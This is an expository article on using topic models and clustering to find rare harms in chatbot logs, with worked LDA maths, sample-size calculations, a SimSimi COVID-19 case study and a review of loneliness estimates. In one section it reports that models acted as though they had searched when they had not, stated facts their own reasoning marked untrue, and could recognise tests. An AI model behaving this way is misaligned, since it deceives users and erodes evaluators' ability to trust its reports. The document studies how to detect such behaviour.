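# Topic modelling of chatbot conversations and the detection of rare harms

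## What topic models do with chat logs, and what makes a hazard rare

A topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts without labelled examples. Given several thousand newspaper articles, it produces lists of words that tend to occur together ("film, music, actor" or "tax, budget, billion") and an estimate of how much of each article belongs to each list. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced LDA, which became the standard topic model, and tried it on newswire stories and scientific abstracts about a nematode worm. Companies that run chatbots hold millions of conversations, far more than their staff could read. They and outside researchers now use topic models, or newer clustering methods with the same aim, to learn what people use chatbots for and what goes wrong.

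Learning what goes wrong is the harder of these jobs, because the worst things that happen in chatbot conversations are rare and topic models can only find themes that recur.

### Why anyone looks in the logs

Before releasing a model, developers test it on prompts written or picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Such tests "can only test for issues we think to look for", according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for clustering conversations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which call tools, go online and work through long sessions, and so may fail in more ways than anyone can list beforehand.

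In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a type of harmful output would become more or less common with the next GPT-5 model. One used a fixed set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. The other took ordinary past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the fixed prompts predicted the right direction in 7 and the ordinary conversations did so in 12. Traditional tests are also easy to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A detector that ran on GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

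Chat logs record whatever happened, including problems nobody foresaw, but those problems are hard to find. A classifier is a model that decides whether a text belongs to a category defined in advance, so it can detect only the kinds of problems someone has already thought of. A topic model needs no predefined categories, which is most of its appeal here.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation, step by step

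LDA first reduces each text to a "bag of words", a count of how often each word occurs, which discards word order. This loss is tolerable when sorting news stories but can be serious in chat logs, where "I want to sleep, not die" and "I want to die, not sleep" become the same bag. Blei and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem when their model assigned the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several topics.

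The model then rests on an imaginary account of how texts come about. A topic, in this account, is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The analyst fixes the number of topics, K, and each text arises as follows:

1. Draw the length of the text, N words.
2. Draw a topic mixture for the text: K shares that add up to one.
3. For each of the N positions, draw a topic according to the mixture, and then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

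The mixture in step 2 comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares. If the shares are θ₁ to θ_K, its density is proportional to θ₁^(α₁−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1), with one positive parameter α for each topic. When the α values are below one, most texts are almost entirely about one topic; when they are well above one, most texts mix their topics more evenly. Because step 3 draws a new topic for every word, a single text can belong to several topics. Simple clustering does not allow this because it draws all the words in a text from one topic.

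Nobody observes which topic a given word came from, so the probability of a word in a text is a sum over all the possibilities:

p(word | doc) = Σ over topics of p(word | topic) × p(topic | doc)

A small invented example may help. Suppose there are two topics, programming and sleeplessness, and a vocabulary of five words.

| Word | p(word \| programming) | p(word \| sleeplessness) |
|---|---|---|
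| python | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| error | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| help | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tired | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| sleep | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A user writes "Python error again, so tired, please help", and the mixture for this message is 75% programming and 25% sleeplessness. The probability of "tired" at any position is then 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.1175. Sleeplessness contributes 0.0875 of that total, so "tired" belongs to the sleeplessness topic with probability 0.0875 / 0.1175, or 74%. The same calculation for "help" gives 31%. In another message, "Tired, can't sleep, help", the mixture is 5% programming and 95% sleeplessness, and "help" belongs to sleeplessness with probability 96%. The model ignores word order, but it still uses the other words in a message to infer the topic of an ambiguous one.

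In practice the analyst has only the word counts and must estimate both the table and the mixtures from them. The exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues used an approximation that alternates between two steps. Starting from a rough guess at the topics, the computer divides each word in each text among the topics, much as in the example, and adjusts the text's mixture to match. Then it adds up these fractions over the whole collection to get new word probabilities for each topic. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

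Rare material gets lost when a topic model adds up word occurrences, because every occurrence carries the same weight and no step accounts for danger. A message from someone who is tired and hopes never to wake up adds its words to the sleeplessness topic, along with thousands of messages about coffee and late shifts. The topics therefore depend heavily on corpus composition, meaning which texts are in the collection and in what proportions after sampling and filtering. Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues also found in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014) that small themes tend to be merged with one another.

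### Choosing the number of topics

LDA takes K as given, so the analyst has to find a value for it somewhere. The older guide is perplexity. One sets some texts aside (10% in the original experiments), fits the model to the rest, and measures how improbable the unseen texts are under the fitted model:

perplexity = exp( − Σ log p(text) / Σ number of words in text )

Both sums run over the texts set aside. Lower perplexity is better. A model that did no better than guessing evenly among 2,000 words would have a perplexity of 2,000. The measure has since become less popular. According to *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024), it often conflicts with people's judgement of the topics, and it measures how well a model predicts new documents, while most users want to study the content of the ones they have.

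A further objection is that giving a rare hazard its own topic improves perplexity so little that no analyst would add one for that gain. Suppose a dangerous theme accounts for one word in 100,000, and that giving it a topic would make each of those words ten times as probable. The average log-probability per word would then rise by about 0.000023, and a perplexity of 2,000 would fall to roughly 1,999.95.

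The usual alternative is coherence, which scores a topic by whether its top words occur in the same texts. UMass coherence divides the number of documents in which two top words appear together by the number containing one of them, then takes the logarithm. NPMI measures how far a pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores are an uneven substitute for human judgement. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) found that people and automated scores differ. Human judgements also varied with the task. One model did better when people had to spot a word that did not belong in a topic, and another did better when people rated the topics.

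A more recent comparison, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026), found a sharper mismatch between coherence scores and human judgement. The researchers fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and had philosophy students look for the intruding word. Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores, but students did worst with it, finding the intruder 69% of the time. They did best with BERTopic, at 90%, although it had the second-lowest coherence. The study used only five annotators and one specialised collection, and the confidence intervals for individual models were wide, but the result is still a reason to be wary of using coherence scores to choose K.

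Even a perfect coherence score would measure only the topics that the model produced, with no penalty for the ones it missed. Prouteau and colleagues note that topics can be coherent and clearly distinct and still cover only the narrow, salient themes of a collection. They advise choosing the number of topics, K, by purpose. A general map may need only 10 to 25 topics, while a search for one narrowly defined theme may need many more. This advice is sensible, but it assumes the analyst knows there is a narrow theme to search for.

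### Embedding and clustering

Many recent studies of chat logs replace LDA with an embed-and-cluster method. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. An algorithm then groups nearby texts, and a final step labels each group. Unlike LDA, this method takes word order into account and can place two messages close together even if they share no words.

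The simplest grouping algorithm is k-means. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, and the computer places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Every text ends up in a group, so a conversation that resembles no other still goes to the nearest centre, and that group's label describes its other members.

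Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, put together a widely used alternative. After the embedding step, a procedure called UMAP compresses the lists of numbers to fewer dimensions, because in very high dimensions the nearest and the farthest neighbour of a text are almost equally distant. HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, then looks for crowded regions, which may differ in how crowded they are, and leaves texts in the sparse areas between them unassigned, as outliers. The labels come from a word score:

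score of word t in cluster c = (count of t in c) × log(1 + A / count of t in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores highly if it is frequent in one cluster and uncommon elsewhere.

HDBSCAN does not require the analyst to set the number of topics, K, but its minimum cluster size indirectly controls that number. Prouteau and colleagues obtained BERTopic models with 10, 25 and 54 topics by changing only this minimum. A theme with fewer texts than the minimum cannot become a cluster, however distinctive it is. Some systems also set a minimum to protect privacy. Clio, for example, discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. If the analyst asks BERTopic for fewer topics, it repeatedly merges the least common topic into the one most like it.

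The outliers may be the place to look for rare hazards, but someone would have to read them. Grootendorst uses HDBSCAN to set outliers aside so that unrelated texts do not make the topics less coherent, and this process does not separate dangerous conversations from garbled ones.

Embed-and-cluster methods also lose information that LDA keeps, because they usually assign each text to a single group. LDA assigned a quarter of the message about Python and tiredness to sleeplessness, but an embed-and-cluster method would most likely group the message with the programming questions and keep no record of the sleeplessness.

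### Four things that people call a rare hazard

How rare a feature is depends on whether its prevalence is measured as a share of users, conversations or messages, and these shares can differ widely. If 35 in 100,000 chatbot replies show some fault and every conversation contains ten replies, between 35 and 350 in 100,000 conversations have the fault, depending on how often faulty replies occur in the same conversations. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If 50 conversations in a collection are dangerous and a classifier flags 200, including 40 of the dangerous ones, its precision is 20% and its recall is 80%. Precision tends to be poor when prevalence is low, because even a small error rate on a vast number of harmless conversations produces many false alarms.

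The term "rare hazard" can refer to at least four different things, some of which are easier to find than others.

A hazard can be rare because few people raise the subject. For example, a handful of users might ask about taking a veterinary sedative that hardly anyone else mentions. The subject has its own vocabulary and its own region among the embeddings, so a topic model or a clustering method could in principle show it, given enough such conversations and a fine enough division. The methods are best suited to this kind of rarity.

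A dangerous conversation can also fall within a common subject. For example, a user might ask for help with a cover letter and mention that if this application fails there will not be another, a possible sign of suicide risk. Either method will group the conversation with other job applications, correctly, since that is its subject. More data will not help, because the method will group similar conversations the same way. The analyst can find the hazard only by changing what goes into the method, for example by screening conversations for signs of distress before clustering, or by clustering descriptions of the user's state of mind instead of the conversations themselves.

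A hazard may also be something the model does, regardless of the conversation's subject. OpenAI gives the example of "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This can occur in a conversation about mortgages, recipes or physics homework, and clustering only the users' messages leaves it out of the data. Such behaviour need not be especially rare. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and 322.3 cases of the model presenting facts that were marked as untrue in its own reasoning, compared with 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm. The evidence for the untrue facts is in the model's private reasoning, and the visible conversation may look ordinary.

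Clustering can still help here if the texts describe behaviour. Li and colleagues used a language model to pick out 1,033 probable failures from about 5,000 coding-agent sessions and describe what went wrong in each. They then embedded and clustered the descriptions, which gave 538 kinds of failure. The themes were about failure because the language model had selected the failed sessions and described what went wrong before the clustering began.

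The last case is a single extreme event, such as one conversation that contributes to a catastrophe. No theme-finding method can show this, even in principle, because one event is not a theme. At best, HDBSCAN will label it an outlier. Sampling of any kind also handles such events poorly. If the possible harm has no upper limit, an event too unlikely to appear in any feasible sample can still dominate the expected harm, and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, no amount of sampling can bound that expected harm.

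### How many conversations it takes

For hazards that do recur, one can calculate how large a sample has to be. If a feature has prevalence p among conversations and an analyst draws n of them independently, the chance that all n lack the feature is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1−p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. That is lower than people often expect. Such samples contain one case on average, but more than a third contain none. Reaching 95% takes about 300,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

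A single case is not enough to form a cluster, however. The table shows how much the requirement grows if a method needs ten cases to form a group, or an auditor needs ten to notice a pattern.

| Conversations sampled | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 2,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

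*Prevalence of one in 100,000 conversations.*

Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and calculated how common a behaviour must be to be almost certain to occur that often. With about 700,000 conversations, and an allowance for up to ten new kinds at once, the threshold was 0.003%, or roughly one in 35,000. Unsafe help with self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, is only just above that threshold, even with a very large sample and an audit assumed to be perfect from the tenth case on. The ten cases must also resemble one another in whatever respect the method compares, and they may not if the danger is scattered over ten different subjects.

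A related calculation, Good–Turing estimation, covers hazards that nobody has named. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. If 1,000 sessions turn up 80 kinds of failure that each occur only once, the next session has about an 8% chance of bringing another new kind. Li and colleagues developed a version that lets a developer check the estimate repeatedly during testing. It took an average of 3,045 of the coding sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That threshold is far higher than one in 100,000, and the calculation doesn't distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones.

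In all of these figures, p is the prevalence in the collection the analyst samples from, which may differ from the prevalence across all chatbot use. The ChatGPT sample excluded temporary chats, business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If a hazard occurs mainly in temporary chats, where people may well put what they would rather not keep, its p in such a sample is close to zero and a larger n makes almost no difference.

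## SimSimi: topic modelling of a social chatbot's logs during COVID-19

SimSimi is a chatbot for small talk that a company in Seoul launched in 2002. During the pandemic, its users told it about masks, fevers and lockdowns. Chin, Lima and colleagues (2023) used LDA to identify the topics of these conversations in *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The study is a good worked example because the researchers reported most of the choices they made in turning the raw logs into topics, including what they discarded.

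SimSimi searched a database of more than 114 million stored exchanges for a close match to the user's message and returned the stored reply, rather than composing an answer as a modern language model does. Users had supplied many of these replies. Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, describe a "teach" function that asked the user for an answer when the app had none and added it to the database. Someone who asked SimSimi about the virus could therefore get whatever answer another user had typed.

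### From the logs to 18 topics

The researchers searched the 2020 and 2021 logs for 25 keywords, including "covid", "lockdown", "mask", "fever" and "vaccine". The keywords came from a World Health Organization tool that tracks talk about the pandemic on social media. The researchers kept the five countries with the most English conversations: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Malaysia and the Philippines.

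Chat messages are often too short to interpret alone, so the researchers joined each message that contained a keyword to the utterances before and after it, and called the result a conversation block. They manually selected the blocks that were at least two-thirds English, and removed offensive material with a toxicity filter and a list of profanities. This left 19,782 utterances in 6,594 blocks. Blocks averaged about 12 words, or four per utterance. Of these blocks, 69% came from Malaysia and the Philippines, and 80% dated from 2020.

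The researchers fitted LDA using a grid search, which meant trying many combinations of the number of topics, the parameter α, and a second parameter, η, which affects the mix of words in a topic, as α affects the mix of topics in a text. They judged the models by coherence and perplexity and chose the one with the best coherence, which had 18 topics and α and η both at 0.1. They assigned every block to its most probable topic. The first author then proposed a label for each topic after looking at its top 30 words and a word cloud, and two colleagues reviewed the labels until all three agreed. Finally, they sorted the topics into five themes.

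| Theme | Share of blocks | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about COVID-19 put to the chatbot | 30.6% | Awareness, opinions, current situation, case and death counts, quarantine tips |
| Preventive behaviour | 25.3% | Lockdowns, social distancing, masks, avoidance, vaccines |
| Outbreak | 16.4% | Spread of COVID-19, Wuhan |
| Physical and psychological impact | 16.0% | Fear, symptoms, deaths |
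| People and life in the pandemic | 11.7% | Small talk, impact on individuals, wishes |

### What users told the chatbot

The largest topic, the spread of the virus, made up 12.4% of blocks. The smallest, at 2.2%, was good wishes, many of them from users who hoped SimSimi itself was keeping safe. Questions made up nearly a third of the collection, even though SimSimi was not designed to give information.

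Fear accounted for 5.7% of blocks and symptoms for 5.6%. Users described fevers and sore throats and asked whether the coronavirus was the cause. The researchers measured emotion with LIWC, a program that counts words from psychological categories such as anger or sadness. Blocks about fear contained more negative words than positive ones, and the negative words tended to express anxiety and sadness. Talk of masks was angrier, while small talk was mostly positive.

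An earlier study of Twitter had found that posts about fear and masks were neutral or close to positive. Chin and colleagues concluded that people express negative emotions more openly to a chatbot, probably because the chats are anonymous and have no audience. This is plausible, but the comparison uses data from two different teams, and emotional words were rare. Even among American users, who were the most negative, only 1.52% of words were negative, or about one word in every five or six blocks.

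These results would be somewhat useful to a health agency deciding what to put in a chatbot's answers. They are much less useful for detecting danger, because the fear topic includes the complaint "Coronavirus is ruining everything" and would also include a message from someone in a panic.

The study also did not check whether SimSimi's answers were correct, which matters when so many users were asking it about a disease. Annotators for the 2025 study did label SimSimi's replies to messages about low mood. Of the 6,150 replies on which they agreed, they classed 49.5% as irrelevant and excluded them from further analysis. Harmful replies were also outside that study's scope, although the researchers saw no consistent pattern of them.

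### What the keywords left out

The keyword search collected only chat that mentioned the pandemic or an illness, so it missed messages about wanting to die if the user didn't mention either one nearby.

SimSimi users did send such messages. In *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, Chin, Song and colleagues (2023) searched the chatbot's logs from May 2016 to December 2020 for "sad", "depress", "hate myself" and similar terms, and found 152,783 utterances from eight countries. They used a classifier to sort these into predefined categories, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In one example from that category, a user wanted to die but was afraid of the pain.

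About half of the classified utterances expressed plain sadness or emptiness. Based on the published counts, suicidal thoughts and trouble eating, sleeping or managing daily tasks together made up at most 2.7%. The classifier was right only about 63% of the time on test messages, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that suicidal talk was uncommon even in a collection chosen for sadness. Both studies include SimSimi messages from 2020. In the COVID-19 study, the topics closest to suicidal talk are fear and deaths, and the deaths topic is about death tolls and mourning.

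The three-utterance blocks further limited what the researchers could see. If a conversation began with a complaint about masks and reached something serious ten messages later, they would have seen only the complaint.

In any case, 6,594 blocks would have been too few to reliably include very rare features. By the calculation in the previous section, a feature would have to occur in roughly one block in 2,200 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

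### A filter that removes what an auditor wants

The toxicity filter was Perspective API, a Google service that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. The researchers removed material that scored above 0.20, which eliminated 13% of all user messages. They also tried a threshold of 0.10, but it would have removed 27%, too much for a study of whole conversations about COVID-19. They then removed more material using the profanity list, but don't report how much.

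The filter made sense for the researchers' aim of learning about health from non-toxic conversations. Earlier research had found that chatbot conversations can be sexually explicit and full of swearing. Without the filter, sexual talk and insults might well have taken up several of the 18 topics and been of no use to a health agency. The researchers also acknowledged that swearing often goes with anger, so removing it could distort the measurements of negative emotion. The distortion was probably uneven, because in the study of sadness, swear words were about twice as frequent among Western users as among Eastern ones. The filter may therefore have removed more from the American data and made American users look calmer than they were.

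A search for harm would have to omit this filtering step. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the service also scores threats, insults, profanity and sexually explicit language. An auditor would want to read the threats and much of the sexual material. The filter also sorts messages by tone, so it can remove a message from someone who swears in acute distress and keep a polite one from someone planning something dangerous.

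The service also gives the same text the same score in every context, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). An insult aimed at the chatbot for fun would get the same toxicity score as that insult quoted by a user who is being abused at home.

The cut-off of 0.20 was strict as well. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, followed a recommendation in the service's documentation and counted a comment as toxic only above 0.75. Papers disagree about what the scores mean. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) treats a score as roughly the share of users who would call a text toxic. On that reading, the researchers dropped anything that more than about one user in five would call toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* rejects this reading because the scores are normalised against a set of texts of which half are toxic, and do not correspond to agreement among annotators.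 Either way, the cut-off must have removed a good deal of mild material too. The profanity list probably removed more. The documentation for offensiveR's *bad_words* (2019), a software package's copy of what appears to be the same list, warns that many of its 1,383 terms do not offend most people.

If the filter removed the same share of blocks as of messages, it removed about 1,000 blocks, more than the largest topic contains. Every remaining block still has three utterances, so the filter probably removed a whole block when it found one offending message.

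The loss is worse for a rare hazard than the overall 13%. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of the original 7,600 or so blocks contained a threat or talk of self-harm, and the filter removed 60% of those because of their language, eight would remain among 6,594. The hazard's prevalence would have fallen by more than half, from 0.26% to 0.12%, and no LDA setting could recover the 12 missing blocks. The smallest published topic has 146 blocks, so the model would most likely have spread the remaining eight among larger topics.

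An auditor with the same tools would do better to keep the rejected messages and read them first. No one could now expect to reproduce the filter exactly, either. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a public collection that included about 22,000 prompts originally classed as toxic. Some 10,000 of them no longer counted as toxic, because the service had changed in the meantime.

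### One topic per block

The researchers kept only the largest topic in each block's mixture. They argued that three short utterances probably concern a single subject, though they acknowledged that topics are less uniform than their labels suggest. They also set α low, which pushes each block's mixture towards a single topic.

The cost is easy to calculate. If the model knew which topic every word came from, its estimate of a topic's share of a block would be

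(n + α) / (N + Kα)

where n is the number of words from that topic, N the number of words in the block and K the number of topics. Take a 12-word block with nine words about masks and three about fear. With 18 topics and α at 0.1, masks get 9.1 / 13.8, or 66%, and fear gets 3.1 / 13.8, or 22%. The assignment rule then counts the block wholly as masks. If 600 blocks looked like this, fear would have a combined weight of about 135 blocks, nearly as much as the whole topic of good wishes, and would gain nothing in the published table.

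The winning topic need not even hold a majority. With 18 topics, anything above one-eighteenth can be enough if the rest is evenly spread.

Some of the paper's examples show the effect. "It's true. I have covid. I love you too" appears under small talk, although the user is reporting an infection. A message from someone worried about a friend's health appears under the impact on individuals rather than fear. Neither placement is exactly wrong, but someone counting sick users from the symptoms topic would miss the first message, and someone looking for worry in the fear topic would miss the second. The researchers listed this as a limitation and suggested that later work allow several labels per block.

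Keeping the full topic mixtures would recover secondary content only where the model has a topic for it. None of these 18 topics was specifically about self-harm, so the mixtures still would not have identified a mention of it in a block about lockdowns.

### Why the researchers could not follow a user

SimSimi does not collect names, ages, genders or addresses, and it replaces strings of digits in messages with asterisks to hide telephone numbers. If that rule covers every string of digits, it would also hide doses of medicine written in digits. The researchers worked only with the extracts containing their keywords, avoided combining data in ways that could identify anyone, and did not quote whole blocks. Their university's ethics board reviewed the study and waived individual consent.

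These precautions protect people who believed they were talking in private, but they also mean that a user who reports a fever on Monday and trouble breathing on Thursday appears as two unconnected blocks about symptoms. Nobody can tell whether someone's messages became more negative over a month, whether a frightened user came back, or how old the user was.

Removing names does not by itself prevent researchers from following individual users over time. For the study of sadness, Chin and colleagues received an app-generated user ID with each message. They sampled one statement per user for part of the analysis, so that talkative people would not dominate it, but they did not study individuals. The data for the 2025 paper also had IDs, but the researchers used only pairs of one message and one reply, under the rules of their ethics board and of SimSimi, because a longer record might reveal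 who someone was. Chin and colleagues said that ethically sourced data covering longer periods would be valuable but are hard to get.

The COVID-19 paper does not describe any limit on how many blocks one person could contribute. Its percentages are shares of blocks and cannot be converted into shares of users, because the 375 blocks about fear may have come from 375 people or from far fewer.

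## Loneliness: how its share changes with the text collected

Researchers who searched SimSimi's logs for "covid" and "sad" found worries about the pandemic and sadness, respectively. Loneliness offers a broader test of how much the choice of text affects the result. Several teams have looked for it, or something close to it, in Reddit posts, on a companion app, in public ChatGPT logs and in the companies' own data. Their figures range from under 0.5% to over 90%. Some of the spread reflects real differences between users, but much of it comes from how each team chose its texts and what it counted.

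### Reddit posts about chatbot addiction

Kasson (2026), in *Identifying Topics Related to AI Chatbot Addiction on Social Media*, coded 365 Reddit posts by hand and then ran LDA and BERTopic on the same posts, which allows a comparison of three methods on one collection. The percentages are rough because this was a student project with a single coder. Kasson searched Reddit for "AI Chatbot Addiction" and then searched for "addiction" in two large forums, one about ChatGPT and the other about Character.AI, a site where users chat with characters that they or other users have created. Kasson also added top posts from two small forums for people who want to stop.

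Kasson read the posts by hand and found loneliness or isolation in 94 of them (26%). It was the most common mental-health concern, but people wrote more often about wanting to quit (55%), losing time (45%) and using chatbots for entertainment (37%), even though one would expect plenty of loneliness in this collection.

Kasson chose seven topics for LDA. The largest, "Emotional Dependency & Loneliness", had 117 posts, or 32%. Its size is weak support for the hand count, because its top five words, "like", "ai", "feel", "just" and "ve" (the end of "I've"), would fit almost any personal post about AI. Kasson matched the topics to the hand-coded themes by label, not post by post, so the number of lonely posts among the 117 is unknown. About 30 of the 94 posts in the hand count would be among them by chance.

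Another LDA topic, "Identity & Self-Perception", had 31 posts and included "character" and "character ai" among its top words. Kasson considers it most likely spurious because "character" was over-represented in the collection. LDA does not separate posts about someone's character from posts about the product Character.AI. Removing product names before fitting the model might well have made the topic disappear.

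BERTopic first produced 62 topics that made little sense, then 13 after tuning. The word "lonely" is among the top ten terms for three of the 13, which together hold 171 posts (47%). But the one cluster that Kasson reads as about loneliness or losing friends holds nine posts (2.5%). A reader could therefore take 2.5%, 26%, 32% or 47% as the share of the 365 posts that concern loneliness. Only the 26% comes from a person reading each post for signs of loneliness.

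Kasson also compared general forums with recovery forums, using the 237 posts in which people described their own experience. Loneliness appeared in 17.3% of the general posts and 32.4% of the recovery posts. The coder, codebook and unit were the same, so this is a fairly direct test of how corpus composition affects the share. A sample with nine general posts for every recovery post would have given about 19%, and the reverse mixture about 31%. The evidence for the difference is only moderate (p = 0.015, in one of 24 comparisons, uncorrected for multiple testing), and Kasson selected posts by search in the general forums but by popularity in the recovery forums.

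Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied the same kind of text more rigorously, with three coders and 334 entries from 14 forums, though they did not test a topic model against the hand coding. They distinguish three types of addiction: to escapist roleplay, to pseudosocial companions and to "epistemic rabbit holes". They used forums partly because cases of addiction are relatively rare. They ranked each forum's posts by how close their embeddings were to a query such as "addiction", then screened the top 100 by hand. This is a sensible way to gather rare cases, but the resulting collection can't be used to estimate how common they are.

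The choice of forums can also bring in different themes. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers and used language models to assign each post one of 14 main themes. "Addiction, Dependency and Relational Displacement" accounted for 14.9%, and "Alignment, Existential and Agentic Risks" for 12.3%. The second figure is largely due to including r/AIDangers, where people discuss whether AI might destroy humanity. The percentages imply a base of about 1,185 posts, roughly half of the collection.

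Allowing only one theme per post also hides loneliness. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a user describes a long dependence on AI "amid social isolation", followed by a distressing reply from the chatbot. They filed the post under mental-health harms and harmful outputs, which is a fair choice of main theme but leaves the isolation uncounted. The SimSimi study's rule of one topic per block has the same drawback.

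Loneliness is also prominent in Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, a qualitative study of 11 forums, including ones for AI girlfriends, Replika and mental health. The researchers were studying how people get emotional support from chatbots, so they reasonably discarded unrelated posts by hand, which left 5,370. Loneliness was therefore prominent among posts chosen for their relevance to emotional support.

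### Character.AI users

Reddit posts describe chatbot use. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also examined the chats themselves. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions.

In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the share of users linked to companionship depended on how the researchers measured it. When asked for their one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of users chose companionship. When asked to describe the relationship in a few keywords, 51.0% gave words that suggested companionship. According to the paper's supplement, that question offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, which may have raised the figure. Among users who donated chats, 92.9% had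 at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

"At least one" is an easy criterion to meet when people donate about 20 sessions each. If only one session in eight involved companionship, independently of the others, about 93% of users with 20 sessions would meet it. The 92.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. Both figures can be right only if most donors had chosen companionship, but according to the supplement, people who chose it were no more likely to donate.

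Zhang and colleagues had a language model summarise each session's main purpose, then used TopicGPT, in which a language model proposes topics and assigns texts to them. A session could have several topics. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions, romantic and intimate roleplay in 68.0%, and risky or dark roleplay in 30.7%. The topics were coherent. In an intruder test that used session summaries instead of words, annotators correctly picked the summary that didn't belong 93.3% of the time.

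But none of these topics is loneliness, and a coherent topic can still mix real and fictional needs. One of the supplement's examples of emotional support is a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy and cope with a role "in an ongoing conflict", with advice from "a wise and experienced being". This looks more like a fantasy character's trouble than the user's own, but we can't be sure from the summaries. The same ambiguity must be very common on a site built for roleplay.

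The donors were not typical users either. They were more willing than other participants to disclose personal matters to chatbots, reported lower well-being, and chose which conversations to share. The survey is more useful here because participants answered a direct question about loneliness, one of six items in a well-being score. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and those who named it had lower well-being. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the chatbots made people feel worse or people who already felt worse sought them out.

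None of the six session topics in the supplement concerns suicide. But the researchers also had a language model sort messages by how much users disclosed, then looked for topics within each level. In the high-disclosure material, suicidal thoughts accounted for 18.0% and emotional distress for 60.8%. Loneliness appears there too, under a topic called "Desire for Friendship". These are shares of a small, selected part of the chats, and some of the suicidal thoughts may belong to fictional characters. Still, suicidal thoughts were present in the data, and they emerged as a topic only after the researchers separated out the messages most likely to contain them.

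### Public ChatGPT logs

The proportions are very different in a general assistant's logs. In *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, De Wynter (2024) randomly sampled 79,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through the site Hugging Face in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o labelled what users wanted. Writing help was the most common at 37%, followed by question answering at 15%. Homework made up 6%, and general conversation only 5%.

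GPT-4o also classified whether each user was lonely, using a prompt that defined loneliness as the lack of fulfilling relationships. It marked the user as lonely in 2,313 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. The paper more prominently reports that users were lonely in 8% of the 30,481 conversations that were not about tasks. But according to its appendix, only 1,595 of the 2,313 conversations were in that group, or 5.2% of it. The 8% seems to come from dividing all 2,313 by 30,481.

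Even 2.9% may be too high. The published accuracy check covers the labels for what users wanted and for the kind and target of toxic content, but not the loneliness label. If GPT-4o found every lonely user and wrongly marked 1% of the others as lonely, about 780 of the 2,313 would be mistakes. It may also have missed lonely people, since someone who feels lonely may ask only for a recipe and never mention the feeling.

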